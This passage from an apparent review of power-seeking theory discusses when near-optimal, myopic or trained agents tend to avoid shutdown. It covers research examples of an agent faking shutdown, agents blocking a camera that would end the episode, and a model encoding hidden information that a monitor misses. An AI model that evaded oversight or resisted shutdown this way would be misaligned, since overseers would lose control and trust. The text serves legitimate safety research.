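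The worst case is the biased agent that adds a fixed bonus to the ghost's utility. With a bonus of 0.2, it goes to the ghost even when the better fruit is worth almost 0.2 more, so it survives for only 47 per cent of goals. The bias lowers its average utility by only about 0.02 from the 0.75 it would get by always choosing the best of the three endings. An agent can therefore score within 3 per cent of the maximum and still lack the tendency to survive. The opposite bias would lose just as little utility and make the agent survive for 83 per cent of goals.

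These figures are probabilities for one distribution of goals. The stronger claim, that survival is favored in every orbit, fails for any ε above 0. In some orbits all the utilities lie within ε of each other, so the agent may always choose the ghost.

### Planners that know only some of their options

A planner may correctly compare the options it knows but be unaware of most of its options. For such a planner, Turner requires that the power-requiring plans it knows contain n copies of the other plans it knows. The earlier proof then applies to the set of known plans, so at least n times as many members of each orbit favour the power-requiring plans as favour the others. As before, the swaps must leave this set as a whole unchanged. The planner must also know the same plans whichever utility function it has.

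In a game with one fatal ending and nine survivable ones, a maximiser that knows all ten has a nine-to-one tendency to survive. If it knows the fatal ending and only two of the others, the ratio drops to two to one. If it knows only the fatal ending, it dies under every utility function, because changing its goal can't direct it to an ending it doesn't know about. Ignorance can even reverse the tendency. In a maze with several ghosts, a planner that knows three ways to die and one way to survive has a three-to-one tendency to die, even if the maze has thousands of survivable endings it hasn't found.

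Not knowing about some actions has the same effect in Turner and colleagues' environment with two hidden actions. If the rewards of its five final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, an agent that knows all the actions goes right with probability 3/5, while one that can't find the hidden actions goes left with probability 2/3.

Turner and colleagues also adapt their definition of POWER to such agents by replacing the best possible policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually come up with. Under this definition, an agent can gain POWER without moving, by learning more about its environment.

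A planner that knows few options doesn't necessarily have a weaker tendency. If it draws three of the ten endings at random and picks the best of them, it still survives nine times out of ten on average, because every ending is equally likely to make the list and to win. The tendency weakens only if the planner is more likely to miss survivable endings than fatal ones. That may well be common, because plans that require power tend to be longer. Pac-Man can end the game by walking into the nearest ghost, but to reach the second level he has to clear a whole maze. (A planner that looks only a few steps ahead will miss the second level for the same reason.)

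### Random outcomes and random actions

An agent that picks an outcome at random tends to survive, but one that picks each action at random usually doesn't. In Pac-Man, most final states lie beyond the first level, so an agent that picks a final state at random usually has to survive that level to reach it, while an agent that presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost.

Choosing an ending at random can give very different results from choosing moves at random. In a corridor with ten junctions, for example, one move at each junction might lead to a ghost and the other further along the corridor. Each ghost ends the game with its own final screen, which makes ten endings, and another 90 endings lie beyond the last junction. An agent that picks one of the 100 endings at random, and knows how to reach it, gets through the corridor 90 per cent of the time, while an agent that picks its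 moves at random gets through about once in a thousand attempts.

Most real agents fall between these two, because they have some idea of where they are going but make mistakes on the way. An agent that takes the wrong turn at one junction in a hundred gets through the corridor on 90 per cent of its attempts, but an agent that does so at one junction in ten gets through on only 35 per cent. Whatever its goal, the second agent is more likely to die in the corridor than to get through. It still aims for one of the 90 endings beyond the corridor whenever its goal ranks one of them highest, but it no longer tends to survive in the sense of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which concerns the outcomes an agent brings about, whatever it was aiming for.

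An agent with a low error rate is not necessarily nearly optimal. In a corridor of 100 junctions, an agent that makes the right move 99 per cent of the time gets through only 37 per cent of the time, and if the ghosts are much worse than the other endings, its policy is far from optimal. A limit on total loss, such as ε, already accounts for this, because an agent in a dangerous environment has to make far fewer mistakes to stay within the same ε.

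### Procedures that approach an optimal policy

Many algorithms, such as value iteration, get closer to an optimal policy the longer they run. Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state. In each round, it replaces each guess with the state's reward plus γ times the highest guess among the states the agent can reach in the next step. With γ below 1, the guesses converge on the true values, and after enough rounds, always moving to the reachable state with the highest guess is an optimal policy.

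Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, if a sequence of decision rules converges to a rule with the n-fold tendency, then every rule far enough along the sequence also has that tendency. If they are right, value iteration would tend to produce power-seeking policies after a long but finite run, even from random initial guesses. They did not prove the conjecture, and nobody appears to have proved it since. Thorstad's 2026 review lists no proof of it among the follow-up theorems.

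Part of the conjecture is easy to prove. If the final rule strictly favours one side for each member of an orbit, then each member settles on that side after some number of rounds. Because an orbit has finitely many members, the whole orbit has settled once the slowest member has.

Ties are harder to handle because the tendency can hold in the limit without holding in any round. Suppose that in round t the agent chooses the ghost, and so dies, with probability 1/2 + 1/(t + 2). This probability converges to 1/2, which satisfies the definition of the tendency because the agent then favours neither option. But in every round, the agent is more likely to die than to survive.

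It is also hard to find a single point from which the tendency holds in all orbits. Say we run value iteration on Pac-Man's three endings with γ = 0.9, and each ending gives its reward forever. The algorithm's initial guess is 1 for the ghost and 0 for each fruit. After any given round, the remaining effect of that guess is the same as adding a fixed bonus to the ghost's reward. The bonus is 0.9 after one round, 0.14 after five and 0.05 after ten. With independent uniform rewards, Pac-Man would choose a fruit for 1 per cent of goals after the first round, 48 per cent after the fourth and 52 per cent after the fifth. By the fiftieth round, the figure almost matches the maximiser's 67 per cent.

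But the bonus never reaches zero, so after any number of rounds the tendency still fails for reward functions whose values differ by less than the bonus. The conjecture could hold in every orbit only if its conditions excluded either these reward functions or biased starting guesses.

### Small changes to the environment

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study near-optimality by starting with an agent that does shut down and asking whether it would still do so in a slightly different environment. This matters because developers test a system in one setting and then use it in another. The paper models shutdown as a set of "safe" states that the agent can never leave.

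Their first result covers all policies within ε of optimal for a known reward function, meaning that from every state the policy's total discounted reward falls less than ε short of the best possible. The environment then changes. For example, one state may split into two, or rewards and transition probabilities may shift a little. If all these policies shut down within N steps on average in the original environment, wherever they start, then in any sufficiently similar environment all policies within ε/2 of optimal shut down within N + 1 steps on average.

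Gunter and colleagues measure how similar two environments are by comparing their states. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are also close. Two environments are close if every state in either has a close counterpart in the other.

The result also requires that no unsafe state in the new environment closely resemble a safe one. To show why, the paper describes an agent that "plays dead". It enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, except that one action earns a tiny reward and has a small chance of returning the agent to work. If that chance is one in a million, the agent stays still for about a million steps and then resumes work.

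The authors suggest that we can see this as deception, but the example is at least as much about a faulty off switch. In their construction, every transition that used to lead to shutdown leads to the imitation instead, so no policy can reach real shutdown.

This result doesn't conflict with the power-seeking theorems. It applies only if every nearly optimal policy shuts down, so the reward function has to favour shutdown by a clear margin. In environments with many other lasting states, few reward functions do that for an agent that maximises average reward. The result shows that when one does, a small enough change to the environment won't alter the agent's behaviour much.

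The second result needs no reward function and no assumption of optimality. Gunter and colleagues take a single fixed policy, such as a language model, which turns a numerical representation of its input into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. These probabilities must not change too sharply when the representation changes. The authors then shift the representations and the environment's transition probabilities slightly, and measure the probability that the system ever shuts down. For small enough changes, they prove that this probability falls by less than B times the size of the change. With one safe state,

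B = (1 / (1 − λ)) × (1 + 1 / (1 − λ))

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more slowly the system approaches shutdown. (Technically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible.) At λ = 0.5, B is 6. At λ = 0.99 it is 10,100, so the bound gives no information unless the change is smaller than about one ten-thousandth on the authors' scale.

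That scale also makes changes look large, because it adds up the shifts in all the states and multiplies the total by the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to use. They also expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because a more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from real use and will represent the two more differently.

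The guarantee rules out sudden drops in the probability of shutdown after a tiny change to the environment, but not sudden jumps. For example, if every action had a one-in-a-million chance of ending the run, an agent that would otherwise have run forever would be certain to stop eventually. The same method therefore can't show that a tendency to avoid shutdown is stable. The paper notes that its definition of safety is narrow, since an agent that resists shutdown at first and stops only when it is too late still counts as having shut down.

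## Short-sighted choice: counting next steps instead of futures

Suppose an agent makes no mistakes and knows all its options but, like the short-sighted can robot, has a discount rate of 0. It never compares whole futures, so the power-seeking theorems might seem not to apply to it.

The theorem about retargetable agents still applies to a short-sighted agent, because swapping the rewards of two next steps still switches the agent's choice between them. The agent therefore tends to choose from the larger set. But the sets now consist of next steps, and the set that leads to most of the futures may contain few next steps.

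Turner and colleagues point out that in the eight-state environment, at a discount rate of 0, going left and going right are equally likely to be optimal if the states' rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. Only the rewards of the two entrances matter, so the extra option in the right room makes no difference. By the same reasoning, leaving ties aside, the left room, the right room and shutdown are each best for a third of goals. The greedy agent still avoids shutdown for two-thirds of goals, but only because two of its three options lead elsewhere. With uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the right room is best for 47 per cent of goals, the left room for 29 per cent and shutdown for 24 per cent.

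Entering a room still counts as power-seeking at a discount rate of 0. As the rate falls to 0, a state's POWER becomes the average of the best reward available one step after it, which is 2/3 for either entrance and 1/2 for shutdown. But the greedy agent ignores this difference because the rewards that make up POWER come one step too late to affect its choice.

### First actions and final screens

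Turner and Tadepalli make the same point with the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest reward. The reward for going down can be swapped with the reward for any of the other four actions, so in every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the others as favour going down. The same is true of any other action.

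Now suppose the player will die unless he goes down the ladder. The count stays the same, because it doesn't depend on where the actions lead, so a greedy agent tends to die. An agent that chooses by long-run results tends to go down the ladder, since that is the only way to reach any of the later screens. This is why the agents that chose among the screens at step 1,000 tended to leave the first room.

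Turner and Tadepalli concede that retargetability over actions "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful" than retargetability over final outcomes. It is less useful because a designer who can only reward individual button presses must already know the route to the treasure.

The two counts can be very far apart. Say an agent has five actions, four of which lead to the same fatal ending. The fifth is safe and lets the agent pick any of 100 survivable endings. Each action pays a reward at once, each ending pays its own reward at every later step, and all these rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that looks only at the immediate rewards survives for 1/5 of goals, while one that looks only at the endings survives for 100/101. At discount rates between 0 and 1, both kinds of reward count:

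| Discount rate | Goals for which the agent survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.38 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| Close to 1 | 99% |

In this example, the agent dies under most goals only if it is very short-sighted, partly because the endings start to give reward on the next step. If the survivable endings were ten steps away, a discount rate of 0.5 would shrink their rewards about a thousandfold.

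A series of greedy choices doesn't produce a tendency to keep options open, either. If every move in the corridor with a ghost at each of its ten junctions has an independent reward, the safe move has the higher reward half the time. A greedy agent therefore gets through for one reward function in 1,024. An agent that chooses among the 100 endings gets through for 90 per cent of goals. The safe move leaves more endings open at every junction, but the greedy agent compares only the rewards of the next two possible moves.

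An agent that moves at random has the same success rate, but its chance of getting through doesn't depend on the reward function. The greedy agent always gets through with the right reward function and never with any other.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

People call an agent myopic for at least three reasons. Its objective may ignore the future, it may search only a few steps ahead, or it may choose one action at a time. These properties affect the theorems differently, and an agent can have one without the others.

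The greedy agent in the corridor has an objective that ignores the future, so showing it everything beyond each junction would not change its choices.

A short search limits what the agent can work out. For example, a can-collecting robot with a discount rate of 0.9 and a low battery needs to look only two steps ahead to see that it should recharge. Recharging and then searching is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 cans, while waiting twice is worth 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. With a discount rate of 0, the robot would not recharge however far ahead it looked.

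Looking two steps ahead is not always enough, and when it isn't, the outcome depends heavily on how the agent scores the positions at the edge of its search. Suppose an agent in the corridor can see three junctions ahead. It sees three ghosts and one stretch of open corridor, gives each of the four positions an independent random score, and heads for the highest. It gets past all three junctions one time in four. If it repeats this with new scores along the rest of the corridor, it reaches the end about one time in 128.

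Even an agent that can see all ten junctions gets through only one time in eleven if it scores the exit as a single position, like each of the ten ghosts. To get through 90 per cent of the time, it has to search past the exit to the 90 endings beyond it, or give the exit a score that reflects them.

An agent can choose one action at a time without being short-sighted. If the score for each action includes everything that follows from it, the agent can take the highest-scoring action at every step and do as well as one that plans its whole route in advance.

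### Greedy choice on long-run value

This is a result of Richard Bellman's, the mathematician who developed the theory of step-by-step optimisation in the 1950s. The value of a state under an optimal policy satisfies

V*(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ × E[V*(s′)] }

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that comes next. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total in the curly brackets is following an optimal policy. It needs to look only one step ahead because V*(s′) already contains the rewards of the best possible continuation.

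For the can robot at a discount rate of 0.9, V* is 16.95 with a high battery and 15.25 with a low one. The high-battery value solves V = 2 + 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 0.9V), because a search collects two cans and leaves the battery low one time in five, after which the robot spends a step recharging. With a low battery, recharging scores 0 + 0.9 × 16.95 = 15.25 and waiting scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 15.25 = 14.23. The robot compares these two scores once and recharges, although waiting has the higher immediate reward.

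An agent that chooses like this is greedy, but it acts exactly as an optimal agent does, so the theorems about optimal agents fully apply to it. The values have to match the goal, so when we swap the rewards of two endings, we also have to recalculate the value of every state on the way to them. A state that leads to many endings then has a high value under most reward functions, so most of them favour survival. If we instead treated the scores of the next steps as free parameters and swapped those directly, we would be counting next steps again.

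In practice, an agent has only estimates of V*. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if every estimate is within ε of the true value, an agent that chooses greedily on the estimates loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

in total discounted reward, compared with an optimal agent.

The proof of the bound starts from the state where the agent's loss is largest, with L as that loss. The action the agent takes there must look at least as good as the best action. At worst, the estimates overstate the value of the future after the chosen action by ε and understate the value of the future after the best action by ε. Both futures are discounted by γ, so the agent loses at most 2γε through this one choice. It can lose at most L again from the next state on, which discounts to γL. So L is at most 2γε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

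If the can robot underestimates the value of a high battery by slightly more than 0.57 and overestimates the value of a low battery by the same amount, waiting scores just above recharging. Once its battery is low, the robot then waits forever, collecting half a can per step for a total of 5 instead of 15.25. Errors of under 4 per cent therefore reduce its reward by 10.25, or about two-thirds, which is exactly the loss the formula gives.

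The loss is so large because the robot repeats its mistake at every step. At an irreversible fork, an agent can make the mistake only once. If it has no choices left afterwards, the same proof bounds the loss at 2γε instead of 2γε/(1 − γ).

Suppose each of Pac-Man's three endings gives the same reward at every step forever, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and each value estimate is off by at most 1 per cent of the largest possible total. The agent then picks an ending whose reward per step is within 0.02 of the best. By the earlier calculation for nearly optimal agents, it survives for at least 64.7 per cent of goals, compared with 66.7 per cent for a perfect maximiser. Moderately accurate long-run values therefore preserve most of the tendency to survive at a single fork, even if they would lead to poor results over many repeated choices.

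An agent may also fail to pick the highest-scoring action. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* show that if the action it picks scores at most δ below the best one at each step, this adds at most δ / (1 − γ) to the loss.

An agent with a small loss can still behave very differently from an optimal one. Singh and Yee warn that if the discount rate is low, a policy that never reaches its goal can have almost the same value as one that goes straight there. At a discount rate of 0.5, for example, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.001 now. An agent that shuts down and never collects it is within 0.001 of optimal, so a guarantee about discounted reward is very weak evidence about whether such an agent will survive.

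### Scores for mobility and resources

When long-run values are too hard to estimate, programmers often use a simpler score. A basic chess program adds up its pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Programs for the board game Othello often count the moves available to each player. Pieces and available moves are useful for many later plans, so a program that maximises these scores will often keep its options open even if it looks only one move ahead.

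An agent that scores positions by the number of moves available will avoid the ghosts in the corridor whatever its final goal is, because a dead player has no moves. It would do so even in a maze with more ways to die than to survive, where an agent that chose among the endings would tend to die. The counting argument, which depends on how many goals favour survival, isn't needed here because the score itself favours open options.

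But the number of available moves only partly measures how many options an agent has in the long run. We can see this with POWER, which depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose an agent in a maze can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one, and every cell has an independent uniform reward. As the discount rate approaches 0, a cell's POWER approaches n/(n + 1), where n is the number of cells the agent can be in after one step. That gives 2/3 for a dead end, 3/4 for a corridor and 4/5 for a junction of three corridors, wherever they are in the maze.

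At a discount rate γ close to 1, the agent can get to the best cell from anywhere and stay there, so all cells have nearly the same POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that when rewards are between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. The small differences depend mostly on how many steps the agent needs to reach the best cell, which could be anywhere. Cells near the middle of the maze therefore tend to have the most POWER, and a junction near the edge has less than a similar junction near the centre.

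An agent that counts the exits from its current cell is in effect maximising POWER at a discount rate near 0. This steers it away from dead ends and anything else that would immobilise it, but may also lead it into a cell with six exits that all lead to dead ends.

### When short-sighted training produces far-sighted behaviour

A developer might make an agent short-sighted on purpose, because an agent that gives no weight to anything after the next step has no reason to prevent people from switching it off later. However, setting the discount rate to 0 during training does not always produce an agent that ignores the future.

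*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Compared with cooperating, defecting raises the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should still defect, because the benefit of cooperating always comes a round later.

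When a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained each agent separately with a discount rate of 0, the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained on its immediate reward. Agents that had cooperated in earlier rounds were getting higher rewards when the training process chose which agents to copy.

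Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. It appeared even when the algorithm compared agents after every round, which left no time for an agent to benefit from its latest move. This is probably because an agent that cooperates in one round is likely to have cooperated in the round before, so its current reward tends to be higher. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer algorithm, which adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the intervals were longer than one round.

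An outer selection step isn't always necessary. Another experiment used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. The agent chose at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. In three out of five runs, it kept cooperating in 80 to 90 per cent of rounds, despite a discount rate of 0. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, its estimate for each action partly reflects the effect of having made the same move in the previous round.

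Moving the agents between copies of the environment after every step largely prevented this, because one agent's cooperation then benefited the next agent to arrive. In most settings, cooperation fell to near the level of agents trained alone, though it still reached 20 per cent with ten agents and one-round intervals. The method failed in a simulated news recommender, where showing users articles changed what they liked and whether they kept using the service. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster.

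None of these agents could be shut down, so the experiments don't test power-seeking directly. They show that agents trained only on immediate reward can learn to give some of it up for a later benefit. The same kind of selection could favour survival. In the corridor, if dead agents earn nothing, population-based training would replace agents that die at the first junction with copies of agents that got further, even though each was trained only on its next move.

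### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

A purely short-sighted agent is of little use for tasks that take many steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the agent's objective short-sighted and letting an overseer do the long-term thinking. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action's score is the immediate reward plus an approval reward, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The agent trains with a discount rate of 0, so it learns to maximise only the current action's score.

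MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, including any that set up a hack. MONA strengthens a preparatory step only if it earns an immediate reward or the overseer approves of it.

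Farquhar and colleagues describe the difference using control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. Whether the agent is still switched on ten steps from now is part of a later state, so the training objective gives it no reason to prevent a shutdown then, unless the overseer approves of preventing it. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

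They compared the two methods in three environments. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. Code that passed them was easy to write but often wrong. The MONA models earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

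In another environment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to make a decision. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Over five runs, ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, which a monitor did not detect. The MONA models scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

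The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to shutdown avoidance. An agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes another block in front of the camera, it can score twice. The second reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so an agent that optimises the sum of its rewards has good reason to disable the device that would stop it. The MONA agent pushed in one block and let the episode end, but it began to block the camera as the horizon over which it optimised its rewards grew longer.

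In these experiments, the overseer's approval did not depend on what happened after the agent's action. The researchers also tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and its final reward served as the approval. The hack came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to take nationality into account. This is a risk because approval based on outcomes estimates long-run value and, by Bellman's result, an agent that chooses greedily on accurate long-run values behaves like a far-sighted one.

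Under MONA, the agent's tendency to keep options open therefore depends on the overseer. The agent will learn to preserve options if the overseer approves of actions because they preserve options, or to shut down on request if the overseer approves of that instead. The method can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, and the agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems.

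They also warn that the method only removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. A model might still pursue long-term plans because of a "character" it acquired in other training. A short-sighted training objective also does not necessarily produce short-sighted behaviour, since language models that learn to predict only the next fragment of text can write coherent paragraphs.

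The overseer in Camera Dropbox had perfect foresight, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task properly. In the data released with the original Camera Dropbox work, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA agents never did so and completed the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this overseer with a learned one. Heath trained one model to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

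In the best run with a learned overseer, the agent never used the hack but completed the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. Heath attributes this to too little training. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agents may not have become skilled enough to exploit any mistakes in the learned approval.

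## Policies produced by training

Heath's agents trained so briefly that they may have behaved well only because they lacked skill. A trained agent's behaviour depends on what it learned as well as on its reward function, so a theory of trained agents has to account for both.

The decision rules in the Pac-Man table take a utility function as input and pick an outcome. A trained policy usually has no such input. For example, a can robot trained to head for base whenever a red light comes on contains no utilities to permute. Turner and Tadepalli address this by treating the whole training process as the decision rule. The developer supplies a parameter θ, usually a reward function, and training returns a policy. The agent's early moves and the starting weights of its neural network are usually random, so each θ gives a probability distribution over policies. Each policy, in turn, leads to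 some outcomes more often than others. Combining these probabilities gives P(A | θ), the probability that an agent trained on θ ends up in A.

In this framework, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. The definition of simple retargetability stays the same, with P in place of p, and the counting theorem applies as before. Suppose we swap two rewards, train a second robot from scratch, and it learns a different rule. Training was retargetable in that case, even if both robots follow fixed rules and never compare outcomes.

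### A criterion for training

Turner has also given a more detailed criterion, which yields the n-fold tendency. Let f(X | u) be the probability that a policy trained on the utility function u brings about something in X. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, and that the swaps φ₁ to φₙ produce them. The criterion is that

f(A | u) ≤ f(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·u)

for every swap and for every u in a set of utility functions that permuting never takes us out of. If it holds, at least n times as many members of each orbit train policies that favour B as train policies that favour A.

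Suppose that training a Pac-Man agent with the ghost worth 10 produces an agent that goes to the ghost in 70 per cent of runs. If we swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry and train again, the new agents must go to the cherry in at least 70 per cent of runs. The same must hold for the apple if we swap its utility with the ghost's instead. The criterion fails if training is worse at producing fruit-eaters than ghost-seekers.

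If every run ends in either A or B, the proof works as it did for rules that look only at expected utility. When training on u leads to A more than half the time, training on each φᵢ·u leads to a different copy of A inside B more than half the time, so u has n partners that favour B. (If some runs end in neither set, the inequality must hold for the copies inside B as well as for A.)

Researchers can test this in simulation, although they can't try every reward function. They would train many agents on one reward function, count how many end up in A, then repeat the process with the rewards swapped and a new batch of agents. In Turner's example, a simulated robot is rewarded for its x-coordinate and learns to move along that axis. Rewarding the y-coordinate instead should produce robots that move along the y-axis just as reliably.

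He also imagines rewarding agents for reaching different regions of Minecraft, a game with a vast world. He expects weak agents to wander near the start whatever the reward, and better agents to often begin by taming a horse, because most regions are far away. If replacing one reasonable reward with another didn't change what the trained agents did, any power-seeking by them would need another explanation.

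### A learner that makes one choice

Turner and Tadepalli first apply the idea to a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several actions gives the highest reward. Here the actions are the five possible first moves in *Montezuma's Revenge*, each with a fixed reward. The algorithm usually repeats the best action it has found but sometimes tries another at random. After a set number of trials, it chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. Turner and Tadepalli show that the algorithm is four-fold retargetable from going down to the other four actions.

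The agent doesn't need to train for long. Suppose it starts with very low estimates for all five actions and picks its first action at random. In 10 per cent of later trials, it tries one of the four actions it currently rates lower. The chance that it still hasn't tried the best action after T trials is 0.8 × 0.975^(T−1), which gives the following figures.

| Trials | Chance of learning the best action |
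|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

With fewer than 20 trials, the learner is more likely to settle on one of the other four actions than on going down, even when going down has the highest reward. With more trials, it favours going down in the one-fifth of permutations where that action has the highest reward, and one of the other four in the rest. The tendency holds in both cases because the learner is equally likely to overlook any of the five actions.

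This symmetry breaks if some outcomes are much harder to find than others, as with the two hidden actions in Turner and colleagues' environment. Moving the highest reward to one of those outcomes will almost never produce an agent that pursues it, because the learner is so unlikely to find it.

### Getting out of the first room

Leaving the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* is also hard to discover by chance. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that are rewarded only at the end of an episode, based on the items they are carrying. The parameter is a list of four numbers that set the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet. Training is retargetable out of the first room if some permutation of these numbers produces agents that leave whenever the original order produces agents that stay.

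The paper's example of a weak learner is DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari games from the screen. DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so it never receives the rewards outside and can't learn from them. The trained agent stays in the room whatever values the developer gives the items, so no permutation of those values can redirect it. In this respect it resembles the rule that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost, although DQN stays because it fails to explore.

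Now suppose a better algorithm can explore the first room and the three to its right. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. An agent that leaves can also finish with a sword, or with both the key and the sword. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the items have different positive values and that the agent knows how to get the sword. They argue that if the agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values then produces an agent that leaves to fetch the sword.

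The swap matters only for an agent that settles for one item. A perfect maximiser that can collect both leaves under every set of positive values, because a key and a sword are worth more than a key alone. The restriction to different positive values also matters. If every item had a negative value, the agent would do best to finish with nothing, which it could do without leaving, however we permuted the values.

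Go-Explore, a later algorithm, records how to return to places it has already reached and explores further from there. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable, since it can find many more combinations of items. They base this comparison on each algorithm's known capabilities and call their analysis of the game semi-formal.

From this they speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable. A useful method has to work for many tasks, so changing the reward should change what the agent learns to do. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for being in the game's initial state and 0 elsewhere, and almost any algorithm will teach it to stay put. If we move the reward to the end of the game, most of the algorithms available in 2022 would fail, but one that explored enough would produce an agent that completes the game. On their account, agents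 at the time posed little danger because they couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

The speculation is plausible for methods that improve by exploring more widely, but a method can also improve by becoming more biased towards what its designers want. Turner's own example is imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy demonstrations. This method has no utility function to permute, and it is biased towards whatever the demonstrators did. A developer could redirect the agent with different demonstrations, but the count over reward functions doesn't cover changes to that parameter.

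DQN shows that a reward can't shape a policy if the agent never collects it. An agent may likewise go through all of training without a chance to resist being switched off, so what it does when it first gets one depends on how its training generalises.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learned some goal in training. They represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the training states were the best available.

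In the game CoinRun, an agent has to run through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" were both compatible with the training data. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a final state, where it collects that state's reward once. The other actions lead to states that the agent can revisit indefinitely, collecting a reward each time. Since training didn't include any of these states, we can swap their rewards without changing how well a goal fits the training data.

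Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, shutdown gives a one-time reward of 8, and the agent can reach a charging bay in two steps and stay there for a reward of 0.5 per step. If discounting starts from the first step after the choice, the discount weights for the steps in the bay sum to 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. The bay is therefore worth 4.5, and the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, the bay is worth 72 and shutdown 0.5, so the agent stays on.

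The general argument has the same form. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to a revisitable state. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must be at least V times that state's reward, so shutdown has the higher reward whenever V is greater than 1. Swapping the two rewards moves the higher one to a state where the agent can collect it more than once, so shutting down is no longer best. If n states have a V above 1, each gives a different swap, and the n-fold tendency follows. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will avoid shutdown for n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set, a share that includes any ties and is 90 per cent when n is nine.

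They list six simplifying assumptions:

1. The agent learns a goal during training.
2. Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set, with equal probability for each member.
3. The environment has finitely many states and actions.
4. No reward is negative.
5. The discount rate is high.
6. The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The fourth is easy to overlook. Suppose shutdown gives the agent a reward of −1 once, and the only alternative is a state that gives −2 at every step. The agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards means shutdown gives −2 once and the other state gives −1 per step, which totals −10 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent still shuts down. When all rewards are negative, an agent has good reason to shut down, and rearranging the rewards may not change that.

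The sixth ensures that training has not fixed the reward of any state the agent can now reach. The argument also seems to need the reverse, that the agent could not have entered the new situation during training. Suppose the new situation was behind a door that the agent could have opened in training but never did. Moving a large reward to a state behind the door might have made the door worth opening. The resulting goal would then no longer fit what the agent did in training, so we couldn't count it. Separate levels of a game avoid this problem, because the agent can't walk from one to another.

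### How much the future has to count

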